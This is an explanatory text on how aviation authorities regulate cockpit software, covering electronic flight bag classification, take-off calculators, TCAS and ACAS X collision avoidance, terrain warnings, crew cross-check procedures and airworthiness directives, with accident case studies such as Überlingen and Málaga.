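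If none of the exclusions applies, the operator identifies the ways the application could fail, including wrong output that nobody detects. The worst effect of these failures, after allowing for crew procedures and training, determines the application's type. An effect worse than minor disqualifies the application. If the same function is also in certified equipment and crews use it in the same way, the operator may not rate its failure as less severe than it is rated there. Inspectors using the Civil Aviation Agency of North Macedonia's *OPS CHK 010 EFB approval checklist* (2026) accept a Type B application if it is on EASA's list or if the operator has shown that it meets these criteria.

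The European and American lists sometimes differ. The minimum equipment list, which sets out what equipment may be out of order at departure, is Type A for the FAA and Type B for EASA, while maintenance manuals are Type B for the FAA and Type A for EASA. The line between "no safety effect" and "minor" seems to be partly a matter of convention, at least for reference documents.

The operator's risk assessment for a Type B application covers undetected errors and the worst credible outcome. The operator may start from the developer's assessment but must account for its own operations. A separate human-machine interface assessment examines how easily crews can use the application, what mistakes they may make and how much work it adds. EASA's *AMC/GM to Part-SPA* (2019) recommends limiting red and amber, and suppressing messages during critical phases of flight as far as practicable. The operator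 must also appoint an administrator to control which software and data are on the devices.

An operational trial follows, normally lasting six months. If the application will have no paper backup from the start, or never had a paper equivalent, the operator also plans simulator sessions covering normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and proposes dates for the authority to observe the application in real flights.

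EASA restricts performance calculations in much the same way as the FAA, but adds a requirement that the application always give the same answer for the same inputs. The interface must also show the critical assumptions behind a result, such as the thrust setting, and delete old results when the pilot changes an input.

European operators have less freedom over updates. They may install security patches, new charts and operating system updates without the authority's approval, but they need approval to change a Type B application's calculation algorithm. The new ranking formula would therefore need approval even if the crew saw no difference on the screen.

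| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | The operator's EFB programme, under A061 | A commercial operator's use of Type B applications |
| Worst permitted failure | Minor | Minor |
| Required equipment | A Type B application may not replace it | A Type B application may not replace or duplicate it |
| New kind of application | Developer sends a hazard assessment to the FAA | Operator classifies it and justifies the result to its authority |
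| Trial | At least six months for a new programme, under the 2019 instructions | Normally six months for a Type B approval |
| Change to a Type B algorithm | Operator may decide if the change is minor | Needs approval |
| Performance data | No extrapolation and no new method | No extrapolation, and identical answers to identical inputs |
| Data-linked weather | Strategic use only | Strategic use only |
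| Own position in flight | Only with an installed display that also shows it | Only with a certified moving map, except when navigating visually by landmarks |

### Private pilots

Most private flying in the United States comes under Part 91 of the regulations, under which pilots may use any Type A or Type B application without formal approval. iPad Pilot News' *Electronic flight bag legal briefing for pilots* (2026) tells readers that the airline circular does not apply to them but is still useful guidance.

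The FAA circular *Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024), AC 91-78A, allows a private pilot to replace paper with an EFB on four conditions. The EFB may not replace required equipment, and what it displays must be functionally equivalent to the paper. The pilot must verify that the information is current and valid. The operator, who in private flying is often the pilot, must make sure the device does not interfere with the aircraft's equipment. The FAA also recommends assessing the interface and training in how to cross-check data, but nobody inspects the results in advance.

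A private pilot can therefore use the same take-off calculator as an airline without a trial, a catalogue or a second pilot to repeat the calculation. Having fewer people at risk on each flight is a reasonable argument for lighter rules, but it does not make the pilot any more likely to notice a wrong answer.

### Can a take-off calculation really be "minor"?

Wrong take-off speeds or thrust settings can destroy an aircraft, and errors in performance data have contributed to fatal accidents. Yet the FAA and EASA both list take-off calculators as Type B, meaning they consider a failure minor.

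EASA explains its reasoning more fully than the FAA. Its classification takes the crew's procedures and training into account, so the grade reflects what should happen when a trained crew receives a wrong answer, rather than what would happen if they used it. EASA expects each pilot to do the calculation independently. The pilots then compare their results with each other and with any other source on the aircraft, and check for gross errors, perhaps with a rule of thumb. If those checks work, a wrong answer delays the crew by a minute or two while they find the mistake.

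The ban on new methods supports the same case, because a correctly working application can only give an answer that the flight manual already supports. Pilots also made mistakes looking up these figures on paper, and a calculator that rejects impossible inputs and records its results may well be safer than a printed table. This is a good reason to allow the calculator, but it does not make the calculator's failures minor.

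The weakness of these checks is that they may not be independent. The two pilots' calculations will agree if both copy the same wrong weight from the load sheet, or if both tablets contain the same wrong runway length or software fault. A rule of thumb may catch a weight that is 100 tonnes out but miss a smaller error that still matters on a short runway. A wrong speed does not look unusual on the screen, and the crew may not notice that the aircraft is accelerating too slowly until they have used most of the runway.

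For installed equipment, the applicant has to justify relying on the crew to respond to a failure. EASA's closest equivalent for tablets is a requirement for tests showing that crews can detect calculation errors using the proposed procedures. It also expects examiners to check that pilots cross-check properly. But a conventional take-off calculator is Type B because it is on the list of Type B applications, so an operator does not have to show from scratch that its failure would be minor.

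The six-month trial is unlikely to settle the matter. Suppose an airline makes 100 flights a day with a new calculator, or about 18,000 in six months, and that a dangerous error gets past the crew once in 100,000 flights. Both figures are invented. The chance that no such error occurs during the trial is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^18,000 ≈ 0.84

The airline would have an 84% chance of completing the trial without a single case of the error. EASA asks that the trial not disprove the risk assessment's assumptions, but a trial this size would rarely disprove a wrong assumption about such an uncommon error.

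The "minor" grade is therefore defensible only when the calculator is used with the checks around it. If an airline let one pilot calculate and the other read the result from the same screen, it would be using the same approved application but would have much less reason to call a failure minor.

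## Collision and terrain warnings: advice that crews must follow

Pilots using a take-off calculator can compare their results before the aircraft moves. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), they have at most about 35 seconds before the other aircraft reaches its closest point, and European rules require them to follow the RA even if a controller instructs otherwise. TCAS therefore has to meet much stricter standards than a tablet application.

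### How TCAS II works

TCAS II, the version that airliners carry, regularly interrogates nearby aircraft by radio. Their transponders, which also answer air traffic control radar, reply with the aircraft's altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the change in distance gives the closing speed. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), advisory circular 20-151C, accepts bearing errors of up to 15 degrees. That is accurate enough to show pilots where to look but not to steer them around another aircraft, so TCAS II recommends only vertical manoeuvres.

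EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), by Europe's air traffic management organisation, traces the main calculation to John Morrel, an American scientist. In 1956 Morrel proposed that a collision alarm should depend on time, not distance:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

A collision alarm set at a fixed distance would come too late for fast encounters or too early for slow ones. Suppose two jets fly towards each other at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so they are 48 seconds apart at 12 nautical miles and 35 seconds apart at 8.75. At a closing speed of 300 knots, they would be less than three nautical miles apart when 35 seconds remained.

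The formula works badly for two aircraft on nearly parallel paths. They may be very close but converging so slowly that the calculated time stays long, and a small turn by either could bring them together. According to the FAA, TCAS uses a fixed distance in such cases. It also applies a vertical test. Two aircraft 1,500 feet apart in height and closing vertically at 3,000 feet per minute will reach the same altitude in 30 seconds.

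The first alert is normally a traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, depending mostly on altitude. The crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but should not manoeuvre yet. If the threat continues, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. A voice announces "climb, climb" or another instruction, and a display shows each pilot the vertical speed to fly. TCAS chooses the manoeuvre to give a minimum vertical separation that rises with altitude from 300 to 700 feet.

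The designers assumed that a pilot would start to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). An RA at 35 seconds therefore leaves 30 seconds to manoeuvre, enough to change height by roughly 700 feet, allowing for the time the aircraft takes to reach that rate. Each further ten seconds of delay reduces the height change by 250 feet.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. EUROCONTROL found that only one aircraft of the pair received an RA in 80% of cases, and both did in 16%. In the other 4%, the second aircraft had no TCAS.

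TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped operating without its crew noticing, which also put its TCAS into standby.

### Why TCAS needs stricter approval than a tablet application

TCAS units have their own technical standard order, TSO-C119, and AC 20-151C covers their installation in an aircraft. The circular sets these probability limits per flight hour:

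| Failure | Near airports | En route |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS does not perform its function | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| No RA when one is needed, and no sign of a fault | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| False RA | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Incorrect RA because of a hardware fault | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

Applicants may assume in their calculations that another aircraft poses a potential threat once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route.

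An incorrect RA, or the lack of a necessary one, counts as a hazardous failure, so developers must write the software to level B of DO-178C or its predecessor. Yet the limits on hardware failures are far looser than the 10⁻⁷ normally required for a hazardous failure. The FAA does not explain the difference in the circular, but it describes TCAS as a supplement to the pilot, who is mainly responsible for avoiding collisions. A missing RA also matters only when controllers and crews have already failed to keep two aircraft apart.

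Unusually, manufacturers do not design the collision logic. Coordination works only if every unit applies the same rules, so the industry standard specifies the logic in detail, including a software design in pseudocode. The FAA and its contractors did the DO-178B work on this shared logic. Each manufacturer remains responsible for programming it correctly and for its own software, such as the part that tracks nearby aircraft. A manufacturer may not use its authority to make minor changes to any software in the same partition as the RA logic.

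The first installation of a manufacturer's system then goes through ground tests, ordinary flight tests and planned encounters with another TCAS aircraft.

Tablet applications avoid all this partly because the agencies expect crews to catch the software's errors. An applicant could hardly argue that pilots will catch a wrong RA, because they are trained to follow it at once, often in cloud and with no other information about the threat.

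### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. Both aircraft had working TCAS II.

One Zurich controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. Technicians were working on the control system, so the visual conflict warning was unavailable and the main telephone line was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict developing but could not get through by phone. The Zurich controller noticed it too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft.

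| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues a climb RA to the Tupolev and a descend RA to the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's RA strengthens to "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report a TCAS descent by radio |
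| 8 | The Tupolev's RA strengthens to "increase climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's pilots followed their RA. The Tupolev's pilots had already started to descend when they received an RA to climb. The co-pilot pointed out the RA, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The controller did not know about either RA and did not register the Boeing crew's report. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren.

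In its 2004 report, the German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew continued to descend against their RA. It also found underlying causes in how the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night, and in the incomplete and partly contradictory guidance on TCAS in international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' manuals. The Tupolev's operating manual described obedience to air traffic control as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

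That makes it hard to attribute the crew's decision to indiscipline. They had two conflicting instructions, and their manual gave them reason to prefer the one they followed. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of an RA to climb. The two aircraft missed each other, but the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

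### How the rules and the software changed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets common standards, revised its procedures in 2003. Pilots must follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only general exception is when following the RA would endanger the aircraft.

European law repeats these duties in SERA.11014, part of the same regulation that gives the pilot in command final authority. Crews must also tell the controller about the advisory as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". A separate rule, CAT.OP.MPA.295, requires commercial operators to have procedures and training for the system.

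The US rule, 14 CFR 91.123, is less direct. It allows a pilot to depart from a clearance in response to an RA and requires the pilot to notify air traffic control as soon as possible, but it does not order the pilot to follow the RA. That requirement comes mainly from each airline's procedures and training. In AC 120-55, its circular on using TCAS II, the FAA told airlines that prompt and correct responses were essential. It allowed crews not to follow an RA if they had definitely seen the aircraft causing it and could keep safely clear. The risk in this exception is that a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

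The software changed more slowly. At the time of the Überlingen collision, TCAS version 7.0 could reverse an RA during an encounter, for example from descend to climb. But the SKYbrary article *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which it failed to reverse an RA while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This could happen when one crew ignored its RA and followed a controller instead, as at Überlingen. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic so that the crew following its RA can get a new instruction in time.

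Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old wording always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but in many recorded cases pilots increased it. Europe has required version 7.1 since December 2015 for turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms or with more than 19 passenger seats. The FAA recommended installing it "as soon as practical", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. AC 20-151C still covers both versions.

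### How often pilots comply

In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, reported measurements of pilots' responses to RAs. They used radar recordings from the Boston area to compare each aircraft's vertical movement after a climb RA with the response the designers had assumed.

- In 13% of cases, the pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed.
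- In 63%, they manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently.
- In 24%, they moved in the opposite direction.

These figures are much worse than one would expect for an instruction that crews practise in simulators. Some of the opposite responses probably came from pilots who could see the other aircraft and judged the climb unnecessary, as US guidance allowed, but radar data cannot show how many. The study also covered only one region and one type of RA in the mid-2000s, before version 7.1, so the percentages do not describe pilots today.

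Manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory (RA) is still the most dangerous response, because it can undo the coordination between the two aircraft's collision avoidance units. A weak response may be enough if the other aircraft is also manoeuvring, but EUROCONTROL's figures suggest that usually only one crew has an RA to follow.

Unnecessary resolution advisories (RAs) make compliance harder. A jet climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft can trigger an RA even though the autopilot is about to level off correctly, because TCAS measures the jet's movement but does not receive its clearance. Crews who have seen many unnecessary RAs may reasonably think the next one is unnecessary too, although they cannot tell from the cockpit.

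### Autopilots that fly the advisory

Airbus offers an autopilot, first approved on the A380 in 2009, that flies the RA itself. If the autopilot is on, it adjusts the vertical speed to the value TCAS commands while the pilots monitor. If it is off, the flight director, a guidance symbol on the main display, shows the pilot what to fly. A related Airbus function reduces the vertical speed when a traffic advisory occurs near the selected altitude, to prevent unnecessary RAs.

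When TCAS is connected to an engaged autopilot, the combined system is no longer advisory. TCAS performs the same calculation, but its output now moves the aircraft's controls unless a pilot intervenes. AC 20-151C does not cover this connection and refers applicants to the FAA's separate guidance on flight guidance systems.

The Boston data are good evidence for the Airbus design, because an autopilot avoids ten-second delays and wrong-way responses to misheard calls. It will also follow a false RA promptly, but this drawback is limited because the rules already tell pilots to follow an RA they cannot verify. A pilot who notices a reason not to follow the RA, such as a mountain below during a descent, can still disconnect the autopilot.

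### Terrain warnings

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a database of terrain and obstacles. It also uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. The system gives a caution when terrain ahead may become a danger and a "pull up" warning when the crew must act immediately.

US airlines have had to carry a terrain awareness and warning system on turbine aeroplanes since 2005. Europe requires one on commercial turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms or with more than nine passenger seats. European rule CAT.OP.MPA.290 requires the pilot flying to correct the flight path immediately when a crew member or the system detects that the aircraft is too close to the ground. On an airliner, that normally means disconnecting the autopilot, applying maximum thrust and climbing steeply. Crews should not delay this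 response to check whether the warning is genuine, particularly at night or in cloud.

Nuisance warnings weaken that response. In 2015 a sightseeing aircraft with its terrain alerts switched off hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing all nine people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the equipment was designed for 700 feet of clearance, while the operator could legally fly at 500 feet, so ordinary flights set off frequent alerts. The pilot's habit of switching off the alerts was a predictable response to equipment that did not suit the operation.

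Three years earlier, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight had struck Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing 45 people. The captain had switched off the warnings because he believed the database was faulty. Indonesian investigators found in a simulation that the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting up to 24 seconds after the first warning.

False terrain warnings can also suppress TCAS advice. AC 20-151C gives windshear warnings first priority, terrain warnings second and TCAS third, and TCAS stops issuing RAs during a windshear or terrain announcement. This order makes sense because a descend RA must not send an aircraft into a hill. But fake satellite navigation signals can cause false terrain warnings at cruising altitude, and EUROCONTROL lists the resulting suppression of RAs as an operational anomaly.

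### ACAS X: advice from optimised tables

The planned successor to TCAS II is a family of systems called ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA. ACAS Xa is for large aircraft, ACAS Xo adds modes for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xa gives pilots much the same kinds of advice as TCAS II but chooses it by a different method.

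Engineers wrote the TCAS II rules by hand and adjusted them over many years. For ACAS X, they first built a model of how two aircraft might move and assigned a penalty to each undesirable outcome. The penalty is very high for a near collision and smaller for unnecessary alerts and reversals. A computer then worked backwards from possible encounters to calculate the penalty for each action in each situation. The aircraft carries the results in lookup tables, so the system does not learn or change its logic in flight.

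The sensors cannot establish exactly what the other aircraft is doing. ACAS X therefore considers several possible situations and weights the costs by their probability. In this example with invented figures, another aircraft is below and may be level or climbing:

| Action | Cost if level (70% likely) | Cost if climbing (30% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2 | 50 | 16.4 |
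| Climb | 12 | 8 | 10.8 |

The expected penalty for no alert is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4. The climb advisory has a lower expected penalty, so the system would issue it even though the other aircraft is probably level. A higher penalty for unnecessary alerts could change the result. The engineers' judgement now goes into the penalties and the model of aircraft movement, where a mistake may be harder to notice than in a written rule.

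Developers tested the tables in a very large number of simulated encounters, using models built from radar records, and compared the results with those of TCAS II. They examined cases where the system performed badly, changed the penalties or the model, and generated new tables. The FAA also conducted flight tests. Simulation on this scale can find rare problems that flight tests would miss, but its reliability depends on how closely the encounter models resemble real traffic.

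In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved mathematically when an advisory would be safe in a simplified model of two aircraft, then compared those conditions with a development version of the tables. In some situations, the tables' advice conflicted with those conditions. Unlike a simulation, which covers only the encounters that someone runs, such a proof covers every situation in its model, but it still depends on assumptions about how the pilots respond.

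RTCA and EUROCAE published the current ACAS Xa/Xo standard in June 2023. As with TCAS II, the standard specifies the shared logic, so manufacturers do not optimise their own tables. The simulations were meant to show, before any manufacturer applied for approval, that the tables contain good advice. ICAO accepted ACAS Xa in November 2022, and Europe approved ACAS Xa/Xo for use in its airspace in March 2025, almost 17 years after RTCA published the TCAS version 7.1 standard.

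### US proposals after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's crew received a TCAS traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact but no RA, because TCAS inhibits RAs close to the ground. It does so because an instruction to descend would be dangerous there and normal airport traffic would trigger too many alerts.

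The main proposal in Congress concerns ADS-B, a system that aircraft use to broadcast their own position. US rules already require the transmitting part, ADS-B Out, in much of the busy airspace. The receiving part, ADS-B In, displays those broadcasts to the crew and can supply data for alerts. ADS-B In alone would not extend RAs to low altitude.

The Senate passed its ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiators announced a final agreement on 7 December 2026. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2031, aircraft that must have ADS-B Out would also need working ADS-B In, and larger aircraft would need integrated systems. The FAA would also have to plan how to advance ACAS X, which could provide better protection at low altitude.

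The agreement would also narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) specifies that routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify. This would make the mandated receivers more useful, since more nearby aircraft would be transmitting.

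The requirement was not yet law on 7 December. Both chambers still had to vote on the final text, which they expected to consider within a larger year-end package. Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026) described lawmakers as ready to vote.

The requirement for integrated systems addresses a dispute over tablets. In November, the Air Line Pilots Association wanted ADS-B In built into the flight deck with visual and audible alerts, and did not want airlines to rely on portable devices (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). The existing limits on tablet applications support the union's position.

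Proposals for runway alerts have moved more slowly. In September 2023, the FAA (2023) asked an advisory committee how to require cockpit alerts for pilots who line up with the wrong surface. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2024) recommended requiring them on newly built large airliners but did not set a date. The committee could not agree on whether airlines should have to retrofit existing aircraft. It also wrote that these notifications would not necessarily have to meet the formal US definition of an alert, which would make approval easier but might mean that some airlines' systems warn less clearly than others.

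The committee's second proposal was that the FAA speed up certification of technology that warns of other traffic on the runway, and then require it on new aircraft. The NTSB recommends retrofitting existing aircraft as well, and has rated the FAA's response to that recommendation unacceptable.

Honeywell's SURF-A, one such system, uses satellite positions and ADS-B to detect aircraft on or near the runway that could cause a collision within 30 seconds, and alerts the pilots by sound and on a display. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Honeywell expected FAA approval in 2026. Such a system can warn of a ground vehicle only if the vehicle transmits its position. In March 2026, an Air Canada jet hit an airport fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia, killing two pilots. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Phoenix's aviation department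 has since planned a study of SURF-A in ground vehicles.

A Senate committee approved a runway safety bill in September 2026. The bill aims to improve training for airport drivers and widen the use of surface safety technology (Daleo, 2026, *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee*). The proposals dated from early July to mid-September in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* do not include a cockpit runway-alerting rule.

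## Procedures, flight manual limits and directives

A take-off calculator's failures count as minor only if two pilots check its answers, so each airline has to decide how they do that. The airline puts the steps in a standard operating procedure (SOP), a written instruction on who does what on the flight deck and in what order. A US rule requires airlines to keep manuals containing such instructions, and the European rule ORO.GEN.110 requires operators to establish procedures for each aircraft type, but neither prescribes the wording.

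### What a procedure has to settle

According to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (AC 120-71B, 2017), a good procedure covers its purpose, when to use it, who performs each step, how to perform it, and how to confirm that it worked. The circular is guidance, but pilots must follow the procedures their airline writes.

The circular recommends that one crew member program the flight computers and another independently confirm the entries, preferably before the aircraft moves. EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2019/008/R* (2019) goes further for take-off and landing performance, stating that each pilot should do a separate calculation. The FAA lets the airline define who creates, reviews and uses these figures, so a US airline could have one pilot calculate them and the other check them.

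Both agencies expect procedures to identify the primary source when a tablet and an installed system give similar information. EASA also expects the procedures to state when crews should use the backup. In flight, certified displays take priority over a tablet chart. When two tablets show different take-off speeds, neither has priority, so a sensible procedure would have the pilots find out why the speeds differ rather than simply pick the higher one. Crews follow a TCAS resolution advisory without making such comparisons because there is no time.

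The operator should also specify when crews may not use an application and what to do if its software or data are out of date. European procedures should prevent both pilots from becoming absorbed in their tablets while the aircraft is moving.

AC 120-71B says pilots should consider that any display or electronic flight bag (EFB) might be wrong, and look for other evidence. The FAA acknowledges that people find it hard to keep watching for errors that rarely happen. Badly designed procedures can make this harder. One airline dropped its requirement for a passenger announcement whenever an aircraft passed 10,000 feet. The announcement had taken one pilot's attention away just when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely.

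### A take-off cross-check, line by line

Each airline words this procedure differently. The version below combines the European guidance with steps that airlines commonly use. Pilots enter the take-off speeds and thrust setting into the flight management system (FMS), a computer installed in the aircraft.

| Step | Error it should catch | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the tablet's software and data versions, and read the notices for the airport | Old runway data or a missed closure | A mistake in the current data |
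| 2. Each pilot enters the weight, runway and weather on a separate tablet | One pilot's typing or reading mistake | A wrong weight on the load sheet |
| 3. Compare the inputs, then the results | A different runway, weight or flap setting | The same mistake by both pilots |
| 4. Compare the results with a rule of thumb or another aircraft source | A gross error in weight or speed | A smaller error that looks reasonable |
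| 5. One pilot enters the results in the FMS and the other checks them against the tablet | Swapped digits or a missed entry | A wrong result copied correctly |
| 6. Before take-off, compare the actual runway and starting point with those in the calculation | A late runway change or a wrong turn | A wrong weight |
| 7. After any relevant change, start again | Results based on old conditions | A change that nobody has told the crew about |

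Step 2 loses most of its value if one pilot reads the inputs aloud and the other types them in, because any mistake the first pilot makes ends up in both tablets. Comparing inputs in step 3 also matters because two errors can cancel out and produce a speed that looks normal.

Even a careful item-by-item check may confirm only that someone entered a value, not that it is correct. SKYbrary's *FMS Data Input Errors* notes that crews often do not compare the take-off weight on the final load sheet, the take-off card and the FMS. Adding that comparison to step 4 would catch a mismatch between the three, but not an error in the load sheet itself.

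Inspectors using North Macedonia CAA's *EFB approval checklist* (2026) check that the airline's procedures include steps 2 to 4. If the application fails, the crew need another way to get the figures, and EASA expects the same kinds of checks on that alternative.

### One calculation or two

At Málaga on 14 April 2016, an Airbus A319 took off from Runway 31 using figures for Runway 13, which is the same runway in the opposite direction. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2017) traced the error to the tablet software. A function for comparing several runways had shown the name, length and engine-failure procedure of Runway 31 beside the speeds for Runway 13.

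Under the airline's procedure, the co-pilot did a single calculation on one tablet, and the commander then read out the flap setting, runway, intersection, length and speeds. The co-pilot entered the data in the FMS and called out "green dot" speed for the commander to compare with the tablet. That speed depends on the aircraft's weight, which was correct, so this last check could not reveal the wrong runway.

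| | Figures used (Runway 13) | Correct figures (Runway 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision speed | 139 knots | 156 knots |
| Speed for raising the nose | 139 knots | 156 knots |
| Assumed temperature for reducing thrust | 63°C | 58°C |
| Height for accelerating after an engine failure | 1,052 feet | 1,666 feet |

The higher assumed temperature also reduced the take-off thrust. Both engines kept working and the take-off was normal, but if one had failed, the crew would have been flying towards rising ground using figures calculated for a departure over the sea. The commander noticed that the speeds were low but assumed the airline had changed its performance calculations.

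Airbus had recommended that each pilot calculate separately. The airline had considered this but kept its own procedure, which it thought suited its operation better. A second calculation using the ordinary single-runway function would probably have revealed the 17-knot difference. But if both pilots had used the multiple-runway function in the same way, they might have triggered the same fault twice.

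Automatic checks might not have helped either. Airbus' *Late changes before departure* describes checks on whether the entered weight is within a plausible range and whether the take-off speeds are in the right order. At Málaga the weight was correct and the speeds were in order.

### What "for situational awareness only" can do

A flight manual limits how crews may use installed equipment. In the United States, section 91.9 of 14 CFR requires anyone operating an aircraft to comply with the limitations in its approved manual. The EU's Basic Regulation also requires operators to follow the approved manual's limitations and related procedures.

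Manufacturers often limit a terrain or traffic display to "situational awareness only". A typical flight manual supplement for a terrain warning system prohibits crews from navigating by its terrain picture. This restriction is binding because it appears in the supplement's approved limitations. The same words in a brochure or on an app's opening screen are not a flight manual limitation. For a portable tablet, the restriction normally belongs in the operator's procedures.

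A flight manual limitation does not change what the pilot sees, and the flight deck may have no means of detecting a breach. A crew lost in cloud may well steer by a clear, detailed terrain picture even if the manual prohibits it. The authority could take action afterwards, but the limitation would not have kept the aircraft clear of the terrain.

Airport moving maps have the same weakness. EASA classifies a wrong aircraft position on such a map as minor because crews are supposed to taxi by looking out of the window. If pilots steer by the map in fog, that classification is no longer justified. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the map could be "a compelling display" and calls for training, because the restrictions on the map's use are a key part of controlling the risk.

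The FAA is stricter where an installed display shows both certified data and an EFB application, since it does not accept training alone as the way for crews to tell them apart. Borders, labels or shading can mark the EFB information, so a crew under pressure can see the difference without having to recall their training. Separate controls or physical distance can also help.

### Directives, alerts and bulletins

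Once a tool is in service, authorities can order a correction or recommend one:

| Document | Issuer | Binding? | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directive (AD) | FAA or EASA | Yes | Those who operate the affected aircraft or maintain its airworthiness |
| Safety alert for operators (SAFO) | FAA | No | Airlines and other operators |
| Safety information bulletin (SIB) | EASA | No | The operators, authorities or others it names |
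| Safety directive | EASA or a national authority | Yes | The organisations it names |
| Service bulletin | Manufacturer | Only if a directive requires it | Owners and operators |

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects the same condition in others of the same design. Anyone who operates the product without complying breaks the law on every flight. An operator can propose another way to correct the problem, but needs FAA approval to use it. An EASA directive on an Airbus does not by itself bind a US airline, so the FAA normally issues its own directive for the same defect.

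European operating rules require an operator to carry out airworthiness directives and any safety measures its national authority orders. Those measures can cover procedures or training as well as equipment.

Alerts and bulletins are recommendations. In January 2024, for example, the FAA issued a safety alert recommending that operators prepare crews for jamming and false satellite navigation signals, which can set off false terrain warnings. A recommendation can still affect an operator if the regulator's inspectors raise the subject at their next visit.

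### Three directives on faulty warnings

Older Boeing 737s used the same intermittent horn for two problems. On the ground it meant the aircraft was not set up for take-off, and in flight it meant the cabin pressure was too low. On 14 August 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways 737 heard the horn while climbing out of Cyprus and mistook it for the take-off warning. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft later crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board.

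In 2006 the FAA ordered flight manual changes to help 737 crews interpret the horn and respond to it. In 2008 it added a briefing on the horn before the first flight of the day. In 2011 it issued its final fix for the 737-100 to -500 models, a directive requiring separate warning lights for the two problems. Until the lights were installed, crews had to remember a procedure to tell which problem the horn indicated. US operators had until 14 March 2014 to install the lights, eight and a half years after the crash.

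A missing message on the Boeing 737 MAX was harder for crews to notice. Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but a software mistake limited the message to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later display update.

After a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an emergency FAA directive gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual for countering unwanted nose-down trim. This interim measure did not restore the missing AOA DISAGREE message, which tells pilots that the angle-of-attack sensors differ. Indonesian investigators found that without the message, maintenance staff lacked a clue that a sensor was wrongly calibrated. After a second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019. Its November 2020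 directive required each aircraft to have new display software, which corrected the message, and changes to the flight controls before flying again.

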